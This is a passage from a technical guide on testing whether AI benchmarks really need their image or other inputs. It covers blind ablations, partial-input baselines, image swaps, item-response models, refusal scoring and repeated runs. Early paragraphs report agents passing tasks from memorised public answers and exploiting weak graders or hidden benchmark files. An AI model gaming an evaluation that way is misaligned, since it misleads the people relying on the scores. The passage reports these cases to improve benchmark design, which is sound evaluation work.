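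A model might name the faulty file without seeing the code for two reasons. The bug report may mention a function or an error message that points to the file, a clue a programmer would use too. Or the model may remember the project, or even the published repair, from its training data. A tester can separate these explanations by using bug reports from projects the model is unlikely to have seen. Finding the file is only the start of the repair, so a high score on this step doesn't mean the model could fix the bug without the code.

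An agent can pass a task from memory when the answer is public. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a task about sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of comparisons that put any list in order. The task identified a publicly documented best solution with 60 comparisons. The agent submitted that solution and received full marks. Its record contained no sign of an independent search, although the environment would have let it test its own designs.

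Shao and colleagues set a condition much like the "only if" part of task validity. For agents, this condition covers more than the questions and answers. The files an agent can read, the tools it can use and the feedback it gets during the task can each give it another way to pass.

### Telling a missing input from a faulty grader

A high score without the intended input can also mean that the grader passes bad work. In that case, the designer may only need to fix the grader, whereas if the task is answerable without the input, the designer has to change the task.

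In ComtradeBench, an agent must fetch trade records from an unreliable data service, clean them and submit them. Two leading models each scored 97.5 out of 100, and a fixed script that used no AI model scored 96.8.

Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, who had built the benchmark, traced this to two causes. The scaffold, the program that connects the model to the task, already did the difficult parts, such as repeating failed requests and removing duplicates. The grader checked the form of the submission and the agent's description of it but never compared the records with the correct ones, so invented records received the same mark as accurate ones.

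They then changed the scaffold and the grader separately for seven models on one of the tasks.

| Who does the work | Original grader | Grader that checks the records |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | All seven models score 0.987 | All seven models score 1.000 |
| Model | Scores range from 0.000 to 0.948 | Scores range from 0.000 to 1.000 |

A better grader alone did not change the ranking, because the scaffold had produced the same correct records for every model. When the models had to produce the records themselves, their scores differed, but the original grader still gave Llama-3.3-70B 0.523 for records that were entirely wrong. With both changes, four models scored 1.000 and Llama scored zero.

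The script's high score could not have shown which of these causes was responsible. A more direct way to check the grader is to submit something deliberately wrong. When the same researchers corrupted one database change in a successful τ-bench run, the score fell from 1 to 0. A wrong answer to the customer also scored 0. So τ-bench's grader detects mistakes when a task calls for a change or a specific reply. The do-nothing agent passes because, on the refusal tasks, the grader has no evidence of a refusal to check for.

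Agents can also exploit a weak grader on their own, for example by finding material that the benchmark was supposed to keep hidden. Shao and colleagues recommend discounting a score only after checking that the benchmark made a shortcut available, that the agent used it, and that the grader gave credit for the result. An agent that opens a hidden file but doesn't use it gains nothing. A do-nothing agent gets an undeserved pass without trying to exploit anything.

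They measure the effect by subtracting the score an agent gets without the shortcut from the score it gets with it. An ablation that blocks only the shortcut can supply the score without it.

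## What does a blind score prove, and what does it leave open?

A blind score above chance proves that a model can answer some of a benchmark's items without the image, but not that the same model ignores the image when it has one. A blind score at chance doesn't prove that the benchmark has no shortcuts.

Without the image, a model has only the text and whatever it learned in training. If it beats chance by more than random variation would explain, those two sources must contain information about some of the answers. The blind score is a minimum for how well the questions can be answered without the image, because another model or prompt might get more out of the same text.

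A blind score doesn't identify which items the model can answer without the input. If a blind model gets 40 of 100 four-option questions right, correcting for guessing suggests that it can answer 20 without the input and got another 20 of the remaining 80 right by chance. Half of its correct answers would then be luck, so one correct blind answer is weak evidence about that item.

### Shortcuts that a blind run misses

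A blind run can reveal only shortcuts that use the text alone. Some shortcuts combine a detail of the text with a detail of the image, so a model that sees only the text or only the image scores at chance.

In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) built an artificial example from SNLI, a dataset in which a model judges whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. They added one code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis, choosing them so that the two words together revealed the label.

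| | Hypothesis has B | Hypothesis has D | Hypothesis has F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise has A | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| Premise has C | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| Premise has E | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Each code word appears once with each label. In the extreme version, where the dataset consists only of these nine pairs, the premise-only and hypothesis-only baselines each see one code word and can get no more than one in three right. A model that sees both code words can learn the table and score 100% without understanding any of the sentences.

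Feng and colleagues found a milder version in the real SNLI. A classifier that saw only the hypothesis scored 70.1%. When they also gave it the last noun of the premise, it scored 74.6%, solving about 15% of the items it had got wrong. For the hypothesis "The young boy is crying", the extra word was "camera", and the classifier correctly switched to contradiction. Similar training items described children smiling at a camera.

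The extra noun is sometimes real evidence. For instance, "train" makes it slightly more likely that a boy is playing with toys. But a classifier given one noun hasn't read the premise, and the usual hypothesis-only check would have labelled these items as hard.

Image benchmarks have the same problem. In *Beyond Question-Based Biases*, Dancette, Cadène and colleagues (2021) searched VQA v2, the dataset of balanced photograph pairs, for shortcuts that combine words in the question with objects that a detection program found in the photograph. They looked for combinations that usually went with one answer. When the question contained "what" and "sport" and the photograph contained a racket, the answer was "tennis" for 99% of the 291 validation questions that fit the rule. The rule fails when the question is about a sports field in the background and the answer is "soccer".

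About 90% of the 1.12 million rules that Dancette and colleagues found combined words with objects. The total exaggerates the rules' variety, because many are near-duplicates. To test whether models depended on the rules, they picked out the 63,298 validation questions for which every applicable rule gave a wrong answer. Four models scored 29 to 31 percentage points lower on these questions than on the whole validation set. ViLBERT, the best of the four, scored 39.2% on them, compared with 67.8% on the whole set.

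Some of that drop may have come from the questions being unusual or hard. The models' wrong answers are better evidence. One rule predicted "skateboarding" when the question contained "what", "this" and "sport" and the photograph contained a skateboard. ViLBERT gave that answer to all 31 validation questions the rule covered, including the four where it was wrong. A question-only network never gave it, so a blind run would have counted these questions as needing the image, although they usually need it only to show that a skateboard is present. Dancette and colleagues chose this rule because it closely matched the models' answers. It therefore shows that models sometimes take such shortcuts, but it doesn't show how often they do.

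A blind score can also be low because the model abstains instead of guessing. In the chest X-ray audit by Lotfinia and colleagues, Gemma-4-26B declined to answer every question about whether a finding was present when the image was removed.

### What a model does when it has the image

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, question the common inference that a model trained on a flawed dataset must be exploiting the flaw. They use a thought experiment like this one: a student can learn a subject properly from exercises that happen to contain giveaways. If the teacher hides the relevant passage, the student has to use the giveaways, but with the passage in view the student may not need them.

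They trained two versions of the language model RoBERTa on SNLI. The version given both sentences scored 91%, and the version given only the hypothesis scored 70%. They then took 300 test items that had been answered correctly by either the hypothesis-only version or a classifier that used only words and short phrases. They rewrote each item's premise so that the correct label changed, and left the hypothesis alone.

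In one item, the hypothesis was "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert." The original premise had the girl walking an ox through a green field, which contradicts the hypothesis. In the new premise, she rides the ox through the Sahara, which entails it. A model that relied only on the hypothesis would keep its old answer and be wrong.

The full-input RoBERTa model got about 73% of the rewritten items right, so it was mostly using the premise. The word-based classifier got 16%, so the items weren't trivially easy. RoBERTa's accuracy was 76% to 90% for five of the six possible label changes, but only 42% for changes from neutral to entailment, where the wording of the hypothesis may still have influenced it. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that partial-input baselines are "agnostic warning signs": a high score means that a full-input model might be ignoring the rest of the input, and a tester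 has to check whether it does.

In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) automated this check and ran it on ten datasets. They replaced one part of an item with the same part of a randomly chosen item and counted how often the model changed its answer. A random premise, for example, should usually make the hypothesis neutral, so the test uses only items that the model first gave another label.

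The results depended heavily on the dataset. After a premise swap, models trained on RTE, a small inference dataset, changed at least 97% of their answers. Models trained on MultiNLI changed only 47% to 82%, which means that many of their answers didn't depend on the premise. On three reading-comprehension datasets, partial-input models scored 32 to 71 points higher than always guessing the most common answer, yet full-input models changed more than 95% of their answers after a swap. A high partial-input score was therefore a poor guide to how full-input models behaved, but a low score was more informative, because models trained on datasets with few partial-input clues nearly always changed their answers after a swap.

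Elazar and colleagues also swapped photographs in VQA v2. BLIP, a model that takes images and text, changed its answer in 65% of photograph swaps and 90% of question swaps. It kept its answer in the other 35% of photograph swaps, but that figure overstates how often it ignored the image, because the old answer can still be right for the new photograph by coincidence. In a hand check of 25 photograph swaps, the old answer was still right in four, mostly for yes/no questions with the answer "no".

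Unlike deleting an input, swapping it keeps the format normal. But a random swap is an easy test to pass, because a model only has to detect that the two parts are unrelated.

A tester who knows the correct answer for the new image can set a harder test. Lotfinia and colleagues did this by swapping in some X-rays that preserved the correct answer and others that reversed it. The useful measure is how much more often the model changes its answer when the correct answer reverses than when it stays the same. The difference is zero for a model that always answers "yes" and about zero for one that changes its answers at random.

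Covering part of an image needs a similar control, so Lotfinia and colleagues also blacked out an equal area away from the finding. Otherwise, they couldn't have told whether a model was affected by losing the evidence or by the black rectangle itself.

The same logic applies to text. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) tests AI judges that look for the error in the record of an agent's failed run. It moves one suspected cue elsewhere in the record and leaves the error in place, so a change in the judge's answer must come from the cue.

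### Why a model can be right without the image

A blind model can succeed for at least five reasons, which have different implications for the benchmark. The table's examples of knowledge and wording come from Zhang and colleagues, who sort benchmark items by the inputs they need.

| Cause | Example | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | A question about which pathway produces oxaloacetate, a chemical in the Krebs cycle | The model still answers correctly when the tester rewrites the question and removes the options |
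| Answer regularities | "Yes" is the right answer to every question in a set | A constant answer beats chance, or a simple model does after training on other items |
| Clues in the wording | "Which object has a green blanket on its back?", with the options bicycle, car, horse and building | The score falls when the tester rewords the clue and changes nothing else |
| Memorised items | The model saw the published question and answer in training | The score falls on new items that the designers wrote in the same way |
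| Luck | The model guesses the right option | The correct answers don't recur when the tester reorders the options |

Several causes can contribute to a blind model's answer on a single item. A model that calls a sidewalk "gray" may know that most sidewalks are gray, or may have learned that "gray" is a common answer in this kind of benchmark. Brown and colleagues' Test-set Stress-Test helps separate the two by measuring how much a model gains from training on the text of other items in the benchmark.

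Memorisation is especially easy to confuse with other causes. Elazar and colleagues gave GPT-3 worked examples from MultiNLI before each question. With more examples, its accuracy rose, but the share of answers that changed when the premise was swapped fell from 93% with no examples to 62% with three sets. They suggest that GPT-3 may have seen the dataset in training and memorised the labels. But any memorised labels would also have been available with no examples, when GPT-3 changed its answer after nearly every swap. It seems at least as likely that GPT-3 learned from the examples the habits of the people who wrote the hypotheses. Testing it on new items from the same writers would help to decide between these explanations, because GPT-3 couldn't have memorised those items but could still exploit the writers' habits.

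In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) propose a different distinction, based on what happens inside the model. They suggest that the model sometimes answers directly from patterns in the text, and sometimes forms an internal representation of an image that isn't there and answers from that.

They first compared each model's answers with and without the image. If the two answers agreed and had similar wording, they labelled the answer "mirage-like". If, without the image, the model responded that it couldn't answer, they labelled the answer "non-mirage-like". They then paraphrased the questions to get both kinds of answer about the same image, and trained simple classifiers to distinguish the two kinds using the model's internal activity while it had the image.

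A linear classifier given one answer at a time was right 57% to 75% of the time, depending on the model and benchmark. A classifier that compared two matched answers was right 71% to 97% of the time, where chance is 50%. The models' internal activity therefore contains some trace of the difference. But the labels are only a proxy for ignoring the image, since a model can use the image and reach the same answer. Ben-Levi and colleagues present the two mechanisms as a hypothesis and haven't tested it by intervening on the activity.

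The distinction matters more for fixing models than for judging a benchmark. An imagined X-ray contains no information about the real one. If a model's imagined images lead to correct answers more often than chance, the information must have come from the text or from training.

### Sorting items by the information they need

To find which items are at fault, a tester has to examine how each input contributes to each answer. Partial information decomposition, a framework from information theory, divides the information that an image and a text carry about the answer into four parts. The examples are again from Zhang and colleagues.

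| Part | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant (R) | Either input is enough | "What is the capital of Wyoming?", with a map that highlights Wyoming |
| Unique to the image (U_image) | Only the image has it | "What type of shoes is the man wearing?", with a photograph of the man |
| Unique to the text (U_text) | Only the text has it | The oxaloacetate question, with a picture of a generic amino acid |
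| Synergistic (S) | It exists only in the combination | The colour of the chair next to the blue couch, in a room with several colours |

If I(X; answer) stands for how much X reduces uncertainty about the answer, the parts add up as follows:

I(image; answer) = R + U_image

I(text; answer) = R + U_text

I(image and text; answer) = R + U_image + U_text + S

These are three equations with four unknowns, so any method of calculating the parts needs a further assumption about what counts as redundant.

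Benchmark designers usually want synergistic items, but synergy doesn't guarantee that an item tests reasoning. In Feng and colleagues' nine-pair dataset, each code word alone carries no information about the label, while the two together carry all log₂ 3 (about 1.58) bits of it. The decomposition therefore classifies the dataset as entirely synergistic, although a model needs only a lookup table to solve it.

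### A statistical model of the four conditions

A simple way to sort items is to run several models with and without each input and subtract the scores. These differences depend on which models the tester uses. Uebayashi, Masui and colleagues (2026) try to correct for this with M3IRT in *Evaluating Cross-Modal Reasoning Ability and Problem Characteristics with Multimodal Item Response Theory*. M3IRT extends item response theory, which exam designers use to estimate test-takers' ability and question difficulty together.

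Each AI model answers each item under four conditions. The answer options are present in all of them.

| Condition | Image (*v*) | Question (*t*) | Terms that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options only | 0 | 0 | Base |
| Image only | 1 | 0 | Base, image |
| Question only | 0 | 1 | Base, text |
| Both | 1 | 1 | Base, image, text, joint |

In the slightly simpler form that Zhang and colleagues use, the probability of a correct answer is

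P = σ(base + *v* × image + *t* × text + *v* × *t* × joint)

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. Each of the four terms has the form *a*θ − *b*, where θ is the model's ability of that kind, *b* is the item's difficulty, and *a* is its discrimination, or how strongly ability affects the chance of success. A program finds the values that best fit all the right and wrong answers.

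In a hypothetical example, the base term for an item and model is −1.1, the image term 0.2, the text term 0.3 and the joint term 2.6. With the options only, the probability of a correct answer is σ(−1.1), or 25%. Adding the image alone raises it to 29%, and adding the question text alone raises it to 31%. With both, the terms sum to 2.0 and the probability is 88%. If the joint term were zero, it would be 35%, so most of the success comes from combining the inputs.

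Uebayashi and colleagues fitted their version, M3IRT, to 24 models and used it to select small sets of informative items. They added items spoiled by swapping images or questions to three benchmarks. On MMMU, the model ranking from a tenth of the items, chosen with M3IRT, had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the original benchmark's ranking, compared with 0.77 for a random tenth. On MathVista, a set of mathematics problems with images, the advantage was small, at 0.92 against 0.89.

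The estimated abilities are less convincing. On MMMU, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got the highest possible text ability and a joint ability of zero. On SEED-Bench, a test of general image understanding, it got a text ability of zero and the highest possible joint ability. The same model seems unlikely to have opposite strengths on the two benchmarks, so these numbers are better read as fitted parameters than as stable traits of Claude.

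SRCoD, the method Zhang and colleagues developed, adds a second source of evidence by first estimating the four kinds of information from the item's image, text and correct answer, without using the models' responses. It then fits the formula starting from this estimate, giving the estimate more weight when it clearly favours one kind. The models' responses can still override the estimate.

After fitting, SRCoD calculates the four probabilities for a model of average ability and scores the item by comparing them. The synergy score is the probability with both inputs minus the higher of the two single-input probabilities. For the hypothetical item above, that is 88% − 31%, or 57 points. The redundancy score is the lower single-input probability minus the options-only probability, which is 4 points for this item. SRCoD would label the item synergistic because its synergy score is the highest.

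### How well the labels match human judgements

Zhang and colleagues tested SRCoD on 1,000 items from each of three benchmarks. They kept only items that at least two of three people could answer with the full input. Five people then answered each item from the image and options, and five from the question and options. They counted an input as sufficient if at least three of the five people answered correctly. They called an item redundant if both inputs were sufficient and synergistic if neither was.

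The table shows how often each method chose the same label as the human test. The models compared ranged from small open ones to Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Method | ScienceQA | MMMU | SEED-Bench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 25.1% | 24.9% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| Information estimate alone | 46.4% | 26.5% | 30.9% | 34.6% |
| Raw score differences | 35.3% | 50.3% | 38.8% | 41.5% |
| M3IRT | 57.0% | 48.6% | 61.8% | 55.8% |
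| SRCoD | 60.7% | 54.8% | 68.5% | 61.3% |

SRCoD beat the raw differences by about 20 points on average, but by less than 5 on MMMU, where the raw differences also did slightly better than M3IRT. SRCoD still disagreed with the human label on almost four items in ten. That is accurate enough to help a designer find suspect items for review, but not to remove items automatically.

Errors in the human labels may explain some of the disagreement. If five people guess independently on a two-option question, a majority will be correct half the time, and the input will count as sufficient even if it is useless. On a four-option question, this happens about 10% of the time. ScienceQA includes two-option questions, so lucky guesses probably affected some of its labels.

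A model may also have learned an obscure fact that the annotators don't know, so that it needs only the question where they needed the image as well. In that case, the model's behaviour is the better guide for auditing a benchmark of AI models. Uebayashi and colleagues found a large mismatch of this kind between M3IRT's joint difficulty and how much people gained from having both inputs, with correlations of 0.35 on SEED-Bench, 0.09 on MMMU and −0.15 on MathVista. The last two figures are weak evidence against M3IRT because the annotators got only 41% of the MMMU items and 23% of the MathVista items right even with both inputs.

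The choice of AI models can also distort the labels. Zhang and colleagues give the example of molecular diagrams, which some of their models read poorly. Those models fail when given only the diagram, so SRCoD may label an item as needing both inputs even though a chemist could answer it from the diagram alone.

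## How should the ablation be run?

A tester should delete the image, leave everything else unchanged, run the test several times and count refusals separately from wrong answers. Each of these choices can change the blind score, so two teams can get different scores from the same model and benchmark.

### Deleting or replacing the image

Deleting the image is the most direct way to find out how much the text alone reveals about the answer. But some models don't accept a question without an image, so *Seeing without Looking* (2026) sends every model a black image in its "no image" condition. A tester can also use random noise or an image from another item.

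These replacements aren't interchangeable. *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision-Language Control* (2026) tested models that choose an action from an image, such as a view of a road. When a grey rectangle replaced the image, the small model SmolVLM chose the same action as before in 90% of cases, but with no image at all it did so in only 10%. SmolVLM reacted mostly to whether it had received an image, and hardly at all to what the image showed. A tester who only deleted images would wrongly conclude that it relied heavily on what the images showed.

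The table shows how often four larger models kept their original action, out of 144 images. The first column is a control in which the model saw the same image again.

| Model | Same image | Blank image | Noise | No image | Image of another scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 98% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 33% |
| Cosmos3-SR-33B | 88% | 22% | 9% | 22% | 48% |
| MiniCPM-V-4.5 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 99% |
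| Kimi K3 | 21% | 23% | 19% | 17% | 21% |

For Qwen2.5-VL-72B, blank images, noise and deletion gave the same result. MiniCPM-V-4.5 changed its action every time the picture was removed, but almost never when it was replaced with a picture of another scene. Some of the unchanged actions may be correct, since the same action can be right on two different roads. Still, testing with only a blank image would have made the model look completely dependent on the picture.

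Swapping in a different picture can't replace deleting the picture either, because the wrong picture can mislead the model and lower its score below what it would get from the text alone.

A model may recognise a black image as a fault and refuse to answer. *To See or To Please* (2026) uses black images as its main blind condition and repeats each measurement with noise as a check. The check takes little extra work, and if the two results differ, the tester knows that the model is reacting to the replacement itself.

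Some testers remove the image in stages. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) divided each image in twelve benchmarks into 64 cells and greyed out a quarter, then half, then three quarters of the cells. Three small models gave the same answer at every stage for 48% to 65% of the questions. They may still have used the image on those questions, because at least a quarter of it was always visible and that may have been enough. With the images removed completely, the models' accuracy was 34% to 38%. Greying out cells is useful for finding out how much of an image a question needs, but it can't replace a blind run.

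### Telling the model that the image is missing

Asadi and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 without images on MMMU-Pro, MedXpertQA-MM and MicroVQA in two modes, mirage mode and guess mode. Both modes used the ordinary prompt, which told the model to answer from the image. In guess mode, they also told the model that "the image has been removed for this question" and asked for a best guess with a reason.

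GPT-5.1 scored lower in guess mode than in mirage mode on all three benchmarks. On MMMU-Pro, it did better in mirage mode in 23 of the 30 subjects, did better in guess mode in 5, and tied in 2. If the two modes were equally good, a split at least this lopsided would occur only about once in a thousand tries, so the difference is probably real.

Asadi and colleagues suggest that when the model treats an image as present, it makes up a plausible one, drawing on hidden patterns in the benchmark. When it treats the image as missing, they suggest, it answers more conservatively and relies on obvious clues in the question.

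There are simpler explanations. A model told that the image is missing may answer more cautiously and decline to choose an option, which lowers its accuracy even if its guesses are just as good. Guess mode also changed more than one thing. It asked for a written reason and kept the earlier instruction to answer from the image, so the prompt contradicted itself. The request to guess "based on your knowledge" may also have steered the model towards facts about the subject and away from clues in the options, which would produce the same drop without any imagined picture.

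A tester could separate these explanations by counting the replies that choose no option and by asking the model to explain its answers in both modes. A third prompt could say that the image is missing and allow the model to use any clue, including the wording of the options. If GPT-5.1 scored as well with this prompt as in mirage mode, the drop would be due to the instructions rather than a different way of working.

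Because a blind score is only a minimum, a tester should run both modes and use the higher score, whichever explanation is right.

### Instructions that change how often models invent images

Prompts also affect how often a model describes an image it doesn't have, which is a different measure from the blind score. Asadi and colleagues found that models did this more often when told to "base your statements on the visual evidence in the data."

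Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, reported that the same instruction had the opposite effect. They tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, on 500 questions, each paired with three unsuitable images: a black one, a wrong one of the right kind (such as another patient's X-ray) and a wrong one of a different kind. They measured how often the model answered as if the image supported the question.

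| Prompt | All unsuitable images | Black images only |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 44.7% | 72.4% |
| Told to rely on the visual evidence | 31.2% | 52.8% |
| Told to answer directly, without explanation | 89.9% | 99.8% |

The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because the set-ups differed. Asadi and colleagues attached no image, so mentioning visual evidence could only strengthen the suggestion that there was one. Ahmed and colleagues always attached an image, so the same words may have made the model more likely to detect that it was black or irrelevant. Ahmed and colleagues' study also used a much smaller model and judged the replies differently. Testing one model with no image and with a black image, each with and without the instruction, would show which difference matters.

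The instruction to answer directly had a much larger effect, probably because it asked for only the option letter on multiple-choice questions, which left the model no room to object that the image was black. A tester who wants to know whether a model notices a missing image has to allow answers in which the model can point that out.

Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, tested 14 models and also found that the prompt mattered. With an ordinary prompt, the models answered 76% to 100% of questions that came with a black or wrong image. When the prompt also asked whether the image was related to the question, the stronger models caught some mismatches, but the weaker ones still labelled most images as related. A model's published rate of invented images may therefore not hold under another prompt.

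### Refusals, empty replies and judges

A model tested without images often declines to answer, and the tester has to decide how to score the questions it declines. Suppose a model declines 40 of 100 four-option questions and answers 36 of the other 60 correctly.

| Rule for refusals | Blind score |
|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 36% |
| Leave them out | 60% |
| Give each one the chance score | 46% |

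Leaving refusals out makes the blind score too high, because the model probably declined the questions it was least likely to get right. The blind score and the full-input score also then cover different questions. Counting refusals as wrong makes the blind score too low. Because retention subtracts the points a model would earn by guessing, a model that declined every question would score zero and have negative retention, even if it could have answered half of them from the text.

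If the model knows nothing about the questions it declined, giving each refusal the chance score comes closest to what it would get if it had to choose. A better solution is to tell the model to choose an option in both conditions and report how often it still refuses. Questions without options have no obvious chance score, so reporting the number of refusals is even more important for them.

A prompt can encourage the model to refuse, as in *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026). The benchmark has 522 free-form questions about images and videos, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones. GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6% with the images and videos and 6.6% without them. The paper describes the two runs as otherwise identical, but the system prompt it lists for the blind run tells the model not to guess if it lacks information. The 47-point gap therefore combines the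 effect of removing the images and videos with the effect of that instruction. Most of the gap would probably remain if the model had to guess, but 6.6% is a low estimate of what it could score from the text alone.

An empty reply isn't necessarily a refusal. In a preliminary study, Ahmed and colleagues sent 4,751 questions to five commercial and open models, usually with a limit of 128 tokens (pieces of words) per reply. GPT-5.5 returned nothing for 79% of the questions without images and 38% of the questions with images. The empty replies to questions with images suggest that the limit cut it off before it could answer. Counting the empty replies as refusals would have made GPT-5.5 look very careful. Ahmed and colleagues counted them separately, which left only 805 questions on which they could compare GPT-5.5's answers with and without the image.

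Free-form answers also need a judge, usually another AI model, and the judge's rules can affect the result more than the replacement image does. Ahmed and colleagues used two judges to count how often Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered as if it had suitable evidence. One judge read only the reply, while the other also read a description of the image the model had received.

| Image given to the model | Judge that reads only the reply | Judge that also knows the image |
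|---|---|---|
| Black | 73% | 72% |
| Wrong image of the right kind | 79% | 37% |
| Wrong image of another kind | 71% | 25% |

The judges agreed about black images but disagreed widely about wrong ones. If a model received a photograph of a whiteboard and described the whiteboard, the first judge could count that as an invented image, while the second could see that the description was accurate. People checked 420 replies and found that both judges had overcounted invented images, the first more than the second. A multiple-choice benchmark with an answer key avoids this problem.

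### Why one run isn't enough

Most leading models vary in their answers to the same question. Asadi and colleagues ran the models they tested at a temperature of 1, which allows random variation, because OpenAI's reasoning models couldn't be set to zero.

Kimi K3, in the first table of this section, is an extreme case. It chose a different action 79% of the time when it saw the same image again, and 77% of the time when a blank image replaced the original. Replacing the image had no more effect than asking again. Without the same-image control, a tester would have concluded that the image mattered a great deal.

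Guo and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra three times without the images and videos. It passed 67 of the 522 tasks at least once, but only 4 on all three attempts. They conclude that it was guessing, mostly on questions with two possible answers. A simple calculation supports this. A model that guesses at random between two answers has a 7/8 chance of being right at least once in three attempts, and a 1/8 chance of being right all three times. Of 67 questions passed at least once, it should therefore pass about one in seven, or 10, all three times. GPT-6 Astra passed only 4, so there is no sign of a sizeable group of questions that it could reliably answer without the images and videos.

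Some of the passes were due at least partly to clues in the question text. One question asked what had created the muddy channel that rescue workers were clearing. The wording makes a flash flood likely, and the model suggested one, but it failed the same question on at least one other attempt. So an answer that changes between attempts can still come from a real clue in the text.

Repeated runs matter most for identifying individual items. At a score of 6.6%, the model passed about 34 tasks per run. Given the numbers above, it must have passed about 28 tasks exactly twice, so any two runs had only about 13 passes in common. A designer who listed suspect questions from one run would get a mostly different list from the next, although the total score would hardly change.

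### Training a model on the test's own text

A blind run shows what a model can already answer without the image, but not what it could learn to answer from patterns in a benchmark's questions. The trained blind networks of 2015 did measure what could be learned, but most benchmarks now come without a training set.

The Test-set Stress-Test by Brown and colleagues gets around this by training on the test itself. It is meant for designers who want to check a benchmark before releasing it, and works as follows:

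1. Split the test questions at random into five equal parts, called folds.
2. Take a language model that can't process images (Qwen2-7B in this case) and train it on the questions, options and correct answers of four folds.
3. Score the trained model on the fifth fold, which it hasn't seen.
4. Start again from the original model and hold out a different fold, until every question has a score from a model that didn't train on it.
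5. Average these scores, then subtract the zero-shot score, which is what the original model gets without any training on the test.

The difference is what the model learned from regularities in the benchmark. For multiple-choice questions, the score is the probability the model gives to the correct option. For numerical questions, the score depends on how close the model's answer is to the correct one. The procedure took 36 minutes on one processor for a benchmark of 5,130 questions.

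| Benchmark | Qwen2-7B, zero-shot | Qwen2-7B, trained on other folds | Gain in points | GPT-4o, blind accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 | 34.0 (multiple-choice part) |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 | 44.8 |
| Video-MME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 | 46.6 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 | 52.3 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 | – |

VSI-Bench tests spatial understanding of rooms shown on video, and CV-Bench tests similar skills on still images. Both use question templates. The answer to over half of VSI-Bench's counting questions is "2". In CV-Bench's questions about which object is closer, books are the right answer in 60 of the 64 questions that mention them, and a bookcase is the right answer in none of the 42 that mention one. A model can learn these patterns from a few hundred examples and apply them to new questions.

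MMStar is a useful control because its designers had already filtered out questions that models could answer from text. In an ordinary blind run, zero-shot scores on MMStar and the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench are similar, at 24.2 and 25.5. But training added 13.6 points on the VSI-Bench questions and only 5.4 on MMStar, a difference that the blind run alone would not have shown.

MMMU shows the opposite pattern. Training Qwen2-7B on its text didn't improve the model's accuracy, yet GPT-4o answered 52.3% of its multiple-choice questions without the images. Brown and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4o's earlier training. MMMU's questions come from many college subjects, so training on a question about art history doesn't help with one about circuits, but a model already trained on both subjects can often answer without the picture. In a separate comparison of three sizes of the same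 image model, blind scores rose with size on MMMU and stayed flat on VSI-Bench, which fits this explanation.

GPT-4o may also have seen some of MMMU's published questions in training. The stress test can't rule this out, because memorised answers would already be present before the extra training. The MMMU result is also less certain than it looks, because the benchmark has only 847 multiple-choice questions, which gave Qwen2-7B far less to learn from than VSI-Bench did. When Brown and colleagues counted correct answers instead of averaging probabilities, the gain on MMMU was 5.4 points, about the same as on MMStar.

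The scoring of unusable answers also affects the measured gain. On CV-Bench, the untrained model often replied with a word instead of an option letter, and Brown and colleagues gave those replies the chance score. Counting them as wrong would have raised the gain from 13.1 to 18.4 points, but the extra points would only have shown that the model had learned the answer format. Repeating the CV-Bench test with other random splits gave gains of 13 to 18 points, while VSI-Bench's gain stayed close to 18.

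Another weakness of random folds is that questions about the same room can end up in both the training and held-out folds. When Brown and colleagues kept all the questions about a room in the same fold, the gain on VSI-Bench fell only from 17.9 to 17.0 points. Most of what the model learned therefore applied to rooms that were not in its training questions.

A large gain matters even if nobody trains on the test, because training data made with the same templates contains the same patterns. Brown and colleagues trained a video model on 10,000 such questions about other rooms. Its VSI-Bench score rose from 36.7 to 57.1 with the videos and almost as much without them, from 25.9 to 44.7, so the improvement is weak evidence of better spatial understanding. The stress test also gives each question a bias score, which designers can use to decide which questions to rewrite or remove.

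### A recommended procedure

These steps suit an image benchmark, and most of them apply to video and agent benchmarks as well.

1. **Fix the rules first.** Before looking at any scores, decide what the benchmark claims to test, which input to remove and how to score refusals.
2. **Change only the image.** Use the same reasoning setting and a generous limit on the length of replies in both conditions. Asadi and colleagues used a lower reasoning setting for GPT without images, because the higher one sometimes never finished. They checked that this made no significant difference on some of the datasets. Leave the benchmark's name out of the prompt, since it can help a model that has seen the questions before.
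3. **Delete the image.** If the model doesn't allow that, use a black image and repeat part of the test with noise. Check what the software actually sent.
4. **Run both mirage mode and guess mode.** Report both scores and treat the higher one as the blind score. A tester who tries many prompts should choose the best one on half of the questions and report its score on the other half, to avoid picking a lucky result.
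5. **Run each condition at least three times.** Average the results for each question, and report refusals and empty replies separately.
6. **Use the stress test where it fits.** It is most useful for benchmarks built from templates or with similar training data in circulation.
7. **Report the vision gap and retention with confidence intervals.** Give them for each type of question as well as for the whole benchmark.

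The interval for the gap should be paired, because the same questions appear in both conditions. If the test in the earlier example has 100 questions, the model answers 70 correctly with the images and 50 without them.

| | Right without the image | Wrong without the image |
|---|---|---|
| Right with the image | 42 | 28 |
| Wrong with the image | 8 | 22 |

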